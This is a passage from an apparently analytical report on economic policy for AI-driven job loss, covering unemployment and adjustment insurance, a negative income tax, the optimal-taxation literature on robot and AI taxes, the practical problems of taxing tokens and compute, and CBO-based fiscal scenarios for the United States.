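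Other proposals tie the benefit to the cause of the job loss. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests exploring "automation adjustment assistance" that could grow with the number of people displaced. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have outlined such a programme based on Trade Adjustment Assistance, and Anthropic reports that it might initially cost about $700 million a year. If it later had to grow, a tax on the AI revenues of very large companies could pay for it.

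The initial $700 million is small next to the shock that Anthropic has in mind. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent would put another 8.5 million out of work. Divided among them, the money comes to about $82 each. To pay each of them $10,000, the programme would have to grow more than a hundredfold while officials were still deciding which job losses qualified.

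Insurance that covers only job losses caused by AI also has trouble finding contributors. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* explains that social insurance usually needs most of the workforce to take part for contributions to cover the benefits. If only translators and programmers paid into an AI fund, it would collect from the people most likely to claim. But if everybody had to contribute, a warehouse worker who lost a job for some other reason would have paid towards a benefit they could not receive.

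A policy's name doesn't reliably show whether the policy is specific to AI. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes what its publisher, the think tank Brookings, calls a "novel strategy" against AI-driven disruption. But under the definitions used here, transition insurance is AI-specific only if claimants must show that they lost their jobs because of AI.

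The plans also differ on how much to pay. Brookings lists the idea of more generous unemployment insurance for white-collar workers, whose incomes are comparatively high and whose jobs are increasingly vulnerable to AI. If a state caps the benefit at $500 a week, a programmer who earned $130,000 a year gets a fifth of their old salary, so a higher cap would help with a mortgage during a short job search. Over many years, though, benefits based on past salaries would preserve the old pay gaps among people who no longer work, which is why Anthropic would move towards a common floor. The two ideas are compatible only if the government can tell a long job search from a permanent loss of work, which it probably can't do early in an AI shock.

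### A negative income tax from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can. It considers scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that needs no human labour. The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

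A negative income tax pays people whose income is low and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the guarantee is $15,000 a year and the payment shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings receives $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives a payment of $10,000, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $30,000. A UBI of $15,000 combined with a 50 percent tax on earnings would leave each of these people with the same income as the negative income tax, but the government would collect and pay out far more money.

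Unlike unemployment insurance, this negative income tax responds to a pay cut in the same job. If a worker's wage falls from $24,000 to $16,000, the payment rises from $3,000 to $7,000, and the increase covers half the loss. But a designer whose pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000 gets nothing, because payments stop at $30,000. A negative income tax therefore prevents poverty better than it insures the middle class, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are middle-class.

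The negative income tax long predates the AI debate. Milton Friedman, an economist who generally wanted less government, popularised it in 1962. Like UBI, it is not specific to AI, and it cannot be copied from another country because none has a full version. The closest American policy, the earned income tax credit, pays only people with earnings.

In decision theory, the "regret" of a policy is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Suppose one policy scores 9 in a mild disruption and 2 in a severe one, while another scores 7 in both. If the best available scores are 9 in the mild disruption and 8 in the severe one, the first policy's worst regret is 6 and the second's is 2. A cautious government would choose the second without knowing which disruption will come. A negative income tax suits this approach because payments rise automatically as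 incomes fall.

The recommendation is only as reliable as the scores behind it, which several software agents produced. The agents can apply the same questions to 24 policies in every scenario, which would be tedious for a human panel. But they can't observe how people would behave in an economy without human labour, because no such economy has existed. The scores for this extreme case are therefore systematic judgments, which are much weaker evidence than a trial.

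*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies on welfare and resilience, feasibility, how well they hold up across scenarios, and "agency and democratic empowerment". The last criterion can change the ranking of policies that pay the same amount. For example, a $15,000 cheque and a $15,000 dividend provide the same income, but the shares that pay the dividend may also give their owner a vote in how the company behaves.

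### Who would own the capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, use that difference to classify schemes by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that earns the income, regardless of how much tax the state raises. UBI gives the least, because citizens can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" gives the shares to citizens themselves, as Anthropic's accounts would do on a small scale.

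Trammell and Ho compare the choice between a basic income and shares to the old debate over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. Anyone with a basic income could spend part of it on shares, so the state needs a reason to hand out shares instead. One possible reason is that people may save too little or invest badly. A second is that widely held capital may protect everyone, including people who hold none, from a few very rich owners. A third is that a large fund may be able to buy into private companies that small savers cannot invest in. None of these reasons is specific to AI, though the second would matter more if nearly all income came from capital.

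One idea in Trammell and Ho's essay has no obvious counterpart in existing welfare states. Citizens could receive equipment, such as robots, with a "kill switch" that lets them shut it down, as workers can now stop production by striking. They admit that this may sound "cartoonish" and would carry immense risks, and they include it mainly to show how far control could go. It would not raise anyone's income, so the case for it depends on whether people whose labour is no longer useful would keep their political power.

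The next table compares the main benefits by who qualifies and who pays. Most of them would make sense without AI.

| Measure | Who qualifies | Who pays | Useful without AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic extension of unemployment insurance | Insured workers, when unemployment is high | Employers' payroll taxes and public budgets | Yes |
| Solidarity Insurance | Unemployed workers who choose a union fund | Employers, workers and the federal government | Yes |
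| Wage insurance | Displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs | Government, partly from savings on other benefits | Yes |
| Negative income tax | Anyone with a low enough income | Taxpayers | Yes |
| Wider capital accounts | Eventually all working-age adults | Government, perhaps with shares in AI companies | Yes |
| Tax credits for keeping workers | Companies that adopt AI and redeploy staff | Taxpayers | Only if extended to other technologies |
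| Automation adjustment assistance | Workers displaced by automation | Government at first, perhaps AI companies later | Only for other kinds of automation |

### Where the authors think existing tools run out

Monroe writes that unemployment insurance was never meant for large, prolonged disruptions, and that it is neither an anti-poverty nor a retraining programme. Equitable Growth urges policymakers to consider the limits of unemployment insurance and other social programmes before a large disruption arrives. These warnings concern particular American programmes, not general instruments.

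Anthropic goes further and warns that traditional safety-net tools "may not be sufficient" in the worst case. Its main reason is that American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital. In the earlier example, output rises from 100 to 135 while wages fall from 60 to 10. If the government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, its revenue falls from 24 to 21.75 even though the economy has grown, and many more people need support.

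This shows only that existing taxes would fail at their current rates. If capital income were also taxed at 30 percent, revenue would be 40.5, and a higher capital gains tax is the first option on Anthropic's own list. An argument for taxing AI itself has to show that governments cannot collect enough from capital in general, perhaps because owners can delay selling their shares or move profits abroad.

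Anthropic's other reason concerns the pace of change. If AI could replace human labour across most of the economy, retraining and job matching might not restore full employment, and the company would then support rules and incentives that slow displacement. Suppose a firm gains $1.20 by automating a task and a worker loses $1. If the government can compensate the worker at no extra cost, both can come out ahead. But if it costs $1.50 in administration and distorted incentives to deliver that $1, full compensation would cost more than the firm gained, and a slower introduction might be better. This is a more serious challenge to Bruenig than a forecast of high unemployment, because it applies even if transfers work, provided they cost enough. Governments would still have to work out which automation to slow.

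The framework's plans for the worst case are also in some tension. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures in that case, because they could strengthen a link between work and income that society might then need to loosen. But it would also increase and extend wage insurance, which pays only people who have found another job.

Dario Amodei uses bolder language than the company's list. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) counts macroeconomics and tax policy among the areas that "need re-imagining in an AI world", and worries that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. He may be right about Congress even if those areas don't need re-imagining. If Congress is slow, automatic extensions of unemployment insurance are valuable because they need no new vote when the layoffs come.

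### What AI companies stand to gain or lose

AI companies have a direct financial interest in which tax a government chooses. A levy on AI use that raised $50 billion would fall entirely on AI companies and their customers, while AI companies would bear only a share of a tax on all profits that raised the same sum. The view that general instruments are enough, which Bruenig reaches from the left, could therefore save these companies considerable money. That does not make the view wrong, but it gives some reason to doubt that the industry favours exotic policies because they make its products look important.

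In 2025 Anthropic said that taxes on computing or AI output deserved serious study, even though they would reduce its own revenue and profit, and it placed them among the ideas for moderate disruption. The 2026 framework includes levies on AI use only for the scenario in which unemployment exceeds every historical peak. This may be because the 2025 list collected other people's ideas while the framework makes recommendations. The change means, however, that taxpayers in general would fund most of the help at 5 and 10 percent unemployment.

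Two of the early measures could also help Anthropic's business. Tax credits for firms that keep their workers when they adopt AI would make adoption cheaper. The other measure would let public accounts hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic does not specify whether the companies would give the shares away, at a cost to their present owners, or the accounts would buy them, which would bring in a new group of investors.

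The company says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends and to pay its "fair share". Alongside the framework, it pledged $350 million, of which $200 million is for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship programme. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation are among the partners of RAISE US, a non-profit with more than $500 million for education and training. The group will start in four states and is also exploring changes to corporate taxes. Its starting budget is less than one year's cost of the modest adjustment programme that Mittal and Manning outlined, and donors, unlike companies that owe a tax, can stop paying when they like.

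Google's position is less direct. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, but the DeepMind Institute describes its essays as conversation starters and not as Google's official view. Their work therefore does not commit the company to anything, including the taxes needed to fund a negative income tax. An endorsement of UBI similarly leaves open who would be taxed to pay for it. Trammell and Ho report such endorsements from technology leaders, including Elon Musk and the investor Vinod Khosla.

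## Tax theory on whether a technology should have its own tax

Most economists who study taxes on machines start from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It implies that a government able to tax incomes and profits well enough should not tax the tools of production, even if it needs a lot of revenue and cares a lot about inequality.

### Production efficiency

An economy is productively efficient when it cannot make more of one thing without making less of another. Taxes on tools interfere with this. Suppose a bakery can make its bread with a machine for 100 a year or by hand for 105. A 10 percent tax raises the cost of the machine to 110, so the bakery makes its bread by hand. The government collects nothing, and the economy uses an extra 5 worth of resources to produce the same bread. A tax on the owner's income or on bread would have raised some money while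 the bakery kept using the cheaper method.

Taxes on income and bread also do damage, because people may work or buy less. Diamond and Mirrlees allowed for this and showed that a government with a wide enough range of taxes on what households earn and buy can do at least as well without taxing tools, and so avoid the waste in production.

Having enough tax instruments is a demanding condition. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that the government must be able to influence every relative price, which means taxing different kinds of workers at different rates even when they earn the same. For example, a roofer and a radiographer who both earn $60,000 would each need their own tax rate. The theorem also assumes competitive markets and a government that can tax away pure profits.

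Where these assumptions hold, the theorem supports relying on general instruments. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the government can tax profits and high incomes more heavily, pay the money out, and let firms choose between software and staff on cost. It does not have to decide what counts as AI. The theorem covers only what businesses use in production. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, so taxing it does not interfere with production.

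Real income taxes do not set separate rates for each occupation. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that a single income tax schedule can still be enough, without a separate tax on technology, as long as workers differ only in how much they get done and not in the kind of work they do. In 1999 Hisahiro Naito identified an exception when the kinds of work differ. If a machine replaces some workers and makes others more productive, taxing it changes their relative wages, which the income tax cannot do directly. Most of the economics of robot taxes grew out of this exception.

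### How large a robot tax should be

Rebelo and colleagues divide workers into routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government sees what people earn but not their occupation or hours. If it gives generous support to routine workers on $30,000, an engineer can claim the same support by working only a few hours a week, which limits how generous the support can be. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the occupations, so the engineer gains less by cutting hours and the government can support routine workers more generously. The drawback is that firms use fewer robots than would be efficient.

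People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. A government can therefore help a 50-year-old machinist without discouraging them from retraining, but generous support for future machinists would give 18-year-olds less reason to learn something else. The best robot tax in the model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next decade and 0.6 percent in the third. It then drops to zero because the workers who chose their occupations before the robots came have retired. For comparison, Rebelo and colleagues put the effective American tax on robots at 1.8 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

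A government would find this schedule hard to keep, because in every later decade it could do better by taxing robots again to help that decade's routine workers. Young people who expected this would train less. The eventual zero tax also depends on workers having something better to train for. Rebelo and colleagues point to earlier work by Ctirad Slavík and Hakkı Yazici, who model an economy with no choice of skills and no technical progress. In that model, the best tax on equipment rises over time and never goes away. If AI learned new cognitive tasks as fast as students did, a permanent tax would be easier to defend.

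Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid most assumptions about how automation works. They ask only how a new technology changes the distribution of wages, and they arrive at a formula for the tax that should accompany the income tax. In simplified notation it is

*t* ≈ average of [ *τ* × (*x* / *R*) × *h* / (1 + *m*) × *g* ]

where the average runs over the whole wage distribution. At each point, *τ* is the income tax rate on an extra dollar and *x* is earnings, while *R* is spending on robots per worker. The letters *h* and *m* measure how strongly hours of work respond to pay, with *h* leaving out the effect of simply being richer. The last term, *g*, is the percentage by which the gap between neighbouring wages widens when the number of robots rises by 1 percent.

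For *g*, Costinot and Werning use estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how industrial robots affected American wages between 1990 and 2007. The average value of *g* is tiny, about 0.005, but the country's total earnings were 245 times its spending on robots, so each dollar spent on robots had a larger effect than *g* suggests. With *h* and *m* both at 0.5, the tax is 4.28 percent. Setting *m* to zero raises the fraction in the formula from a third to a half and the tax to 6.42 percent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports a lower range of 1 to 3.7 percent from the version of the paper accepted by a journal. The tax is small in both versions, and Werning describes people who want a steep one as "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

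The best tax on robots does not necessarily rise as robots become cheaper and better. In Costinot and Werning's simple model, inequality rises as robots improve, but the best tax falls because each additional robot adds less to inequality.

Their simulations show that a high robot tax can be the best remaining option for a government that cannot reform its income tax, but that it achieves very little. A government that cares only about the worst-off and can set both taxes freely would tax robots at 5.4 percent. If its income tax is fixed at a flat 27 percent, the best robot tax rises to about 126 percent, but the benefit from that tax is orders of magnitude smaller than the benefit from reforming the income tax.

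Neither set of numbers applies to AI. Industrial robots mostly hurt low- and middle-paid workers, whereas AI may do more harm to programmers and lawyers. If it does, *g* is negative and the formula yields a subsidy. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) starts from the view that AI seems to reduce wage inequality, and finds that taxing AI becomes optimal when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. Rapid progress in AI could soon bring that about, according to the paper.

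The seemingly perverse result that AI should be subsidized while lawyers are losing their jobs follows from how Costinot and Werning measure welfare. Their measure depends on the distribution of living standards, not on who has moved within it. A lawyer whose income falls from $150,000 to $80,000 makes that distribution more equal. The model leaves out the idea behind unemployment insurance, that the fall itself gives the lawyer a claim to help.

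### Workers who need time

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, study how displaced workers move to new jobs. A worker's income might fall from 100 to 40 during two years of retraining, then recover to 90 for eight years. Average income over the decade is 80, and with a cheap loan the worker could spend about that much every year. But banks seldom lend to people without a job, so the worker has to live on 40 during retraining.

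A firm deciding when to automate weighs present costs against future gains at the market interest rate. But workers who lose income and cannot borrow need money now far more than that rate reflects. Firms therefore automate too fast, and slowing them down can make the economy more efficient even if the government has no interest in redistribution. Cheap public loans or better unemployment insurance would address the cause directly. The more of the lost income these programmes replace, the weaker the case for a tax on automation.

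*Optimal Gradualism*, by Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo, makes a related case for temporary taxes on new technologies. If an occupation has 10,000 workers and 300 retire each year, software can replace 300 jobs a year without layoffs, and young people can choose other work. If the software replaces all 10,000 jobs within two years, about 9,400 people lose their jobs. Replacing only 300 jobs a year would take about 33 years, and the economy would go without most of the savings in the meantime, so the best pace is between the two. A tax that starts high and then falls delays some of the layoffs without permanently blocking the technology.

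Anthropic cites both papers in support of the tax credits it proposes for companies that keep their workers when they adopt AI. Because a company loses the credit if it dismisses workers, the credit works much like a tax on automation. Anthropic also warns that these incentives can prop up low-productivity firms.

Timing is the practical weakness of all these schemes. A temporary tax helps most in the first years, before workers have had a chance to adjust. If Congress needs three years to agree on one, the 9,400 people in the example will already have left. Neither argument is specific to AI, since a sudden advance in ordinary warehouse machinery would justify the same tax.

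### When a transfer cannot compensate

So far the difficulty has been that governments compensate people badly. Some automation creates too little wealth to compensate anyone.

A firm pays a worker 100 for a job that a machine could also do, and the worker could earn 70 elsewhere. If the machine costs 60, the firm gains 40 by switching and the worker loses 30. The government can tax the firm 35 and give it to the worker, which leaves both 5 better off. If the machine costs 90, the firm gains only 10 and the worker still loses 30. Even if the government took the firm's whole gain, the worker would be 20 short, and somebody else would have to pay the rest.

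The firm buys the machine in both cases because it compares the price with the wage of 100. But by employing the worker there, the economy gives up only 70, the value of the work this person would do elsewhere. Buying the machine therefore uses resources worth 90 to free labor worth 70. The other 30 of the wage is economic rent, which may come from a union contract, an employer who pays above the market rate to keep staff loyal, or a skill that only this employer needs. Removing that rent is a saving for the firm but only a transfer within the economy as a whole.

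If the wage had been 70, no firm would have bought the machine for 90. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms therefore tend to automate jobs that pay rents, because replacing those workers saves the most. This can cause large losses for workers and small gains in productivity.

A tax of 30 on the machine would fix both cases. The cheap machine would cost 90, so the firm would still buy it, and the expensive one would cost 120, so the firm would keep the worker. But the same tax does harm where there is no rent. If another firm pays 70 to someone who could earn 70 elsewhere, a machine that costs 60 is a real saving of 10, and the tax would block it. To set the tax correctly, officials would have to know the rent in each job, which employers and workers both have reasons to misreport.

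The firm and the worker could sometimes solve the problem themselves by agreeing on a lower wage. At a wage of 85, the firm saves 15, more than the 10 it would save with the expensive machine, and the worker is better off than at 70. A union that knows the price of the machine might strike that bargain. Such a bargain is harder to reach where a company has one pay scale for thousands of people, or where people work well because the wage is high.

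The price of the machine also matters, and AI prices change quickly. A system that costs 90 this year may cost 60 in two years, when replacing the worker would create enough value to compensate them. That would favour delaying the replacement, unless the price falls only because companies buy early.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason why firms might automate too much: laid-off workers spend less, which reduces other firms' sales. If a market has *N* firms and automating a task destroys demand worth *ℓ*, the firm that automates bears *ℓ*/*N*, and the proposed tax charges it for the remaining *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). With ten firms and lost demand of 20, the firm bears 2 and the tax is 18. Collecting the tax would require data on how much each firm automates, which the paper acknowledges is a practical challenge. Benefits that keep up laid-off workers' spending would shrink both *ℓ* and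 the tax, so unemployment insurance reduces part of the loss the tax is meant to correct, without requiring that data.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when a government should influence which technologies people develop, for example by taxing robots or favouring tools that make workers more useful. They find that such intervention is worth more when safety nets are less efficient. Anthropic cites the paper to support its own argument that automation should slow down where the tools for compensating workers are imperfect. By this reasoning, the case for an AI tax is stronger in the United States than in Norway, and improving American benefits would weaken it.

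Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering technology becomes more useful when it first devalues labour, but less useful beyond a critical point, where the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Trying to preserve the value of human work achieves little once very little of that value is left. In this model, the most extreme case therefore calls for more of what tax and benefit systems already do, although people often assume that more extreme effects require more policy aimed at AI itself.

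Anthropic's timetable fits this better than it first appears. Its levies on AI use would come too late to slow automation, but they are meant to raise money. The rules and incentives that would slow displacement start at about 10 percent unemployment. Anthropic insists that they apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

### A tax code that favours machines

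A tax system can also unintentionally encourage firms to automate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the US system does, because it taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software.

For example, suppose a job pays 70 after tax to someone who would otherwise stay at home and values that free time at 70, so the wage includes no rent. Taxes on the job come to 25, so the employer pays 95. An untaxed machine does the same work for 90. The employer saves 5 by buying the machine, but the economy spends 90 to replace time worth 70.

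The direct remedy is to tax work less and equipment more, so that taxes no longer influence the choice between them. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a separate tax on automation becomes useful when the government cannot correct these two rates. This argument supports neutral taxation, but advocates of AI taxes often present it as a case for an AI tax. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), for example, defines a robot tax as one that restores neutrality between human and automated labour.

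An AI-only levy would not restore neutrality. Suppose the law taxes work at 25 percent and all equipment at 5 percent. A levy that raises the rate on AI to 25 percent would leave every other machine with its tax advantage over workers. A company that wants to close its call centre could then buy an old-fashioned phone menu instead of an AI agent, dismissing just as many people and giving its customers worse service. Taxing all equipment alike would remove the tax incentive to choose the phone menu over the AI agent.

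How heavily to tax capital in general is a separate, older dispute. People supply capital by saving, and they may save less if a tax lowers their return. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd concluded in the 1980s that the tax on capital should be zero in the long run, though later work, including Slavík and Yazici's, has found reasons for a positive one. Production efficiency does not settle the dispute, because it allows a tax on savers' returns and rules out only taxes that make one tool more expensive than another. A "neutral" tax system therefore need not tax work and capital at the same rate.

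South Korea adopted the best-known "robot tax" by reducing its incentives for firms to deploy robots, as Dizikes notes. This cut a subsidy, so it was a step towards neutrality. European Union policymakers considered an actual robot tax but did not enact one.

### Taxing computing, tokens and AI use

American politicians have moved from proposals to tax robots to proposals to tax AI. Besides the bills by Sanders and Wyden, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists Senator Mark Kelly's proposal for a fund that technology firms would finance, Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for an AI tax, and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in the country.

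Virginia's tax has the simplest justification, because data centres can raise their neighbours' electricity bills. In June 2025 a utility in Ohio told households to expect an increase of $27, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on electricity use makes the companies take account of such costs, much as a pollution tax does, but it has little to do with lost jobs.

A tax meant to follow AI's effects on work and income needs another base. One candidate is computing, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Irwin and colleagues concede that such a tax may be easier to audit than the one they prefer. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of the work it replaces. If a company halves the arithmetic its model needs to build a website, the tax also halves, even though the web designer is just as redundant. *Redistributive Policies for the Times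 of Transformative AI* (2026) also distinguishes hardware, such as chips and robots, from the AI software that runs on it.

Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) discusses two similar proposals, a charge per token suggested by the investor Mark Cuban and a "Token Tax" in a worker-protection plan by the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow. The paper objects that a provider can redefine the token. Each company decides how its software divides text, so a company that divided the same paragraph into half as many tokens would halve its tax. The paper also cites an estimate that prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a $1 charge on tokens that sell for $10 would be a 10 percent tax in the first year and twenty times the price in the second.

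Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the price, which avoids both problems. This turns the token tax into a sales tax on AI, for which the number of tokens hardly matters. Yet much of their paper is about how to count tokens. Cloud companies would check the numbers that AI companies report. If that failed, a commission would assume a typical number for each model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods do not work yet, and they have no answer so far for companies that run freely available models on their own machines and send nobody a bill.

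A bigger difficulty is that the tax would not reach businesses that replace workers with AI. To avoid distorting production, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, which is consistent with Diamond and Mirrlees. A bank that replaces its clerks with AI would therefore pay nothing, while a pensioner who asks a chatbot about a rash would pay 10 percent. The exemption that makes the tax efficient also removes any effect on a firm's choice between people and software. Without the exemption, the tax could slow displacement, but it would also hit hospitals that buy AI to help their nurses see more patients.

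The table compares the main options, including a tax on unusually high profits in any industry.

| Tax base | How companies could avoid the tax | What it would hit by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | More efficient models; data centres abroad | Weather forecasting, film effects, ordinary cloud services |
| Number of tokens | Redefining the token; running models in-house | Uses that help workers |
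| Price of AI services | Shifting the price to other parts of a bundle | Uses that help workers |
| Profits of AI companies | Moving profits abroad or to another division | Products unrelated to AI |
| Excess profits of all companies | Moving profits abroad | Rewards for risky investments that happened to succeed |

All of these tax bases except the last require the government to define AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity used for a search engine counts as AI-related if the searches later help to train a model. They also describe a long supply chain, in which one company trains a general model and many others train it further for their own purposes. A tax on all training would push a small medical software firm to use the general model as it is, even if further training would have made the model safer. Exempting small firms helps, but it also gives companies a reason to stay just below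 the threshold or split in two.

A special tax on AI services is even harder to apply when they are sold in a bundle. If a company sells office software with a built-in AI assistant for $30 a month, it can declare that the software costs $29 and the assistant $1. Tax officials would then have to estimate what the assistant would sell for on its own, although nobody sells it that way. The same problem arises inside large companies, where an AI division can sell its model cheaply to the advertising division and so report little or no profit.

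The case for taxing AI sales may be strongest in countries without large AI companies. They can do little about profits earned in California, but they can tax what their residents buy. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, has objected that a domestic AI tax only makes untaxed foreign models more attractive. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that this objection does not hold for an importer such as Britain, provided that the tax falls on value recognised in Britain, because the tax then raises the same revenue wherever the servers are. Retaliation is the greater danger. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened European countries with tariffs when they introduced taxes on digital services.

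Value-added taxes already have a base close to the one Irwin and colleagues want, and they don't require a definition of AI. Many countries charge them on digital services that consumers buy from abroad, and businesses can generally reclaim what they pay. But a value-added tax does not single out rents. To do that, Faivre and Cen consider taxes on profits above a normal level. If a company has invested 1,000 and a normal return is 8 percent, a profit of 300 contains an excess of 220, which the government can tax more heavily in any industry. Setting the normal return is difficult because some of the excess compensates investors for the risk of losing everything. A government that taxed only AI companies this way would face the same difficulty and would also have to decide which companies counted as AI companies.

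## Budget scenarios for existing taxes and benefits

Several groups of American economists have estimated what AI would do to the federal budget if Congress left taxes and benefits as they are. They mostly find that faster growth would help the budget more than lost jobs would hurt it, though usually by too little to stop the national debt from outgrowing the economy. The estimates are less useful for judging whether people who lost their jobs would have enough to live on.

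### Four scenarios for the United States

Dynan and colleagues start from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) thirty-year forecast, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then use CBO's estimates of how faster productivity growth would change that forecast to model four AI boom scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them. CBO already assumes that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and the scenarios come on top of that.

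The main input is total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. CBO expects it to grow by 1.1 percent a year in most of the private economy. The first three scenarios raise that to 1.6 percent, which makes GDP about 16 percent higher after thirty years than it would otherwise be. The fourth raises it to 2.1 percent, which makes GDP 35 percent higher.

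| Scenario | Fall in number of workers | Effect on debt after 30 years (percent of GDP) | Debt in 2056 (percent of GDP) | Responses added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. All incomes rise in proportion | None | −39 | 136 | Keep spending and taxes in line with GDP |
| 2. Only the top fifth gains | None | −49 | 126 | More progressive taxes, wider means-tested benefits, more free or cheap public services |
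| 3. As 2, but many people lose jobs while new jobs appear | 2 percent | −49 | 126 | Larger unemployment insurance, wage insurance, training |
| 4. Permanent job loss, and all gains go to capital owners in the top fifth | 6 percent | −49 | 126 | Subsidised and public jobs, earlier retirement, UBI, higher taxes on capital, public ownership |
| 4 with gains taxed at the top fifth's average rate | 6 percent | −94 | 81 | As in 4 |

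The same growth reduces debt more when all of it goes to the richest fifth, because progressive taxes then collect more revenue. The budget loses some of this advantage because fewer poor families earn enough to leave Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The budget can therefore improve while the distribution of income worsens.

In the third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any one time, more than the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs that the United States lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. The debt figure is the same as in the second scenario because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up the lost labour, and they do not include the cost of supporting those out of work. They also leave this cost out of the fourth scenario.

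A rough calculation suggests that the missing cost is manageable. Six percent of the American labour force is about 10 million people, and paying each of them $15,000 a year would cost about $150 billion, or half a percent of today's GDP. If the number of recipients grew evenly to that level over thirty years, the payments would add about 8 percent of GDP to the debt before interest, and debt would still be far below CBO's forecast.

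The tax rate on capital makes a much bigger difference. Dynan and colleagues set it at 15 percent in the fourth scenario. New investments that earn only a normal return are taxed at about 10 percent, because the law treats spending on equipment generously. Profits above a normal return and income from existing assets are taxed at about 28 percent, counting both corporate and capital gains taxes. The rate is 19 percent if AI's gains are split equally between the two categories, and 15 percent after allowing for evasion. At 25.9 percent, the average federal rate for the top fifth, the debt reduction would be 94 points instead of 49, and debt would end up lower than it is today. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* concludes that how the government taxes capital matters more for the debt than whether it taxes AI.

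The equal division is a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If AI's gains were all monopoly profits and rising values of existing assets, current law would already take about 28 percent of them before evasion, slightly more than the top fifth pays on average. The federal government would therefore collect more revenue from a few dominant AI companies than from thousands of competing firms with new equipment and ordinary profits.

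### Why much of the improvement may be illusory

In the first scenario, extra revenue accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, net of the effect of higher interest rates. The other 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP.

Some of that shortfall follows from the law. Social Security pensions depend on past wages when a person retires, but afterwards they rise only with prices. If AI doubled wages over twenty years, somebody who had retired at the start would receive the same real pension throughout, while new pensioners would receive much more. The rest follows from forecasting conventions. Dynan and colleagues assume that spending on defence, research, transport and other programmes that Congress funds annually falls from 6.1 percent of GDP to 4.5 percent, and CBO's method would lower it to 4.0 percent.

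Apart from pensions and the big health programmes, federal spending has grown roughly in line with GDP for decades, and so has revenue. Public services also have to compete for staff, so if engineers' pay rises elsewhere, the government has to pay more to employ the same number. If lawmakers kept all spending other than interest in line with GDP, the 30 points would disappear and AI would reduce the debt by only about 9 points.

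The progressive income tax does little to change this. Tax thresholds rise with prices rather than real incomes, so growth gradually moves people into higher brackets, but after thirty years this raises revenue by only 0.14 percent of GDP.

Debt could turn out higher or lower depending on interest rates. CBO expects rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If rates stayed where they are, debt would be another 12 points lower. But heavy borrowing to build data centres and power stations could push rates higher than CBO expects.

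### Estimates for the next ten years

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, count some of the costs of job losses. They model a conventional productivity boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one that improves health, and a combination of all three. A once-in-a-generation boom could cut the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036, but factors particular to AI could erase more than half of that improvement.

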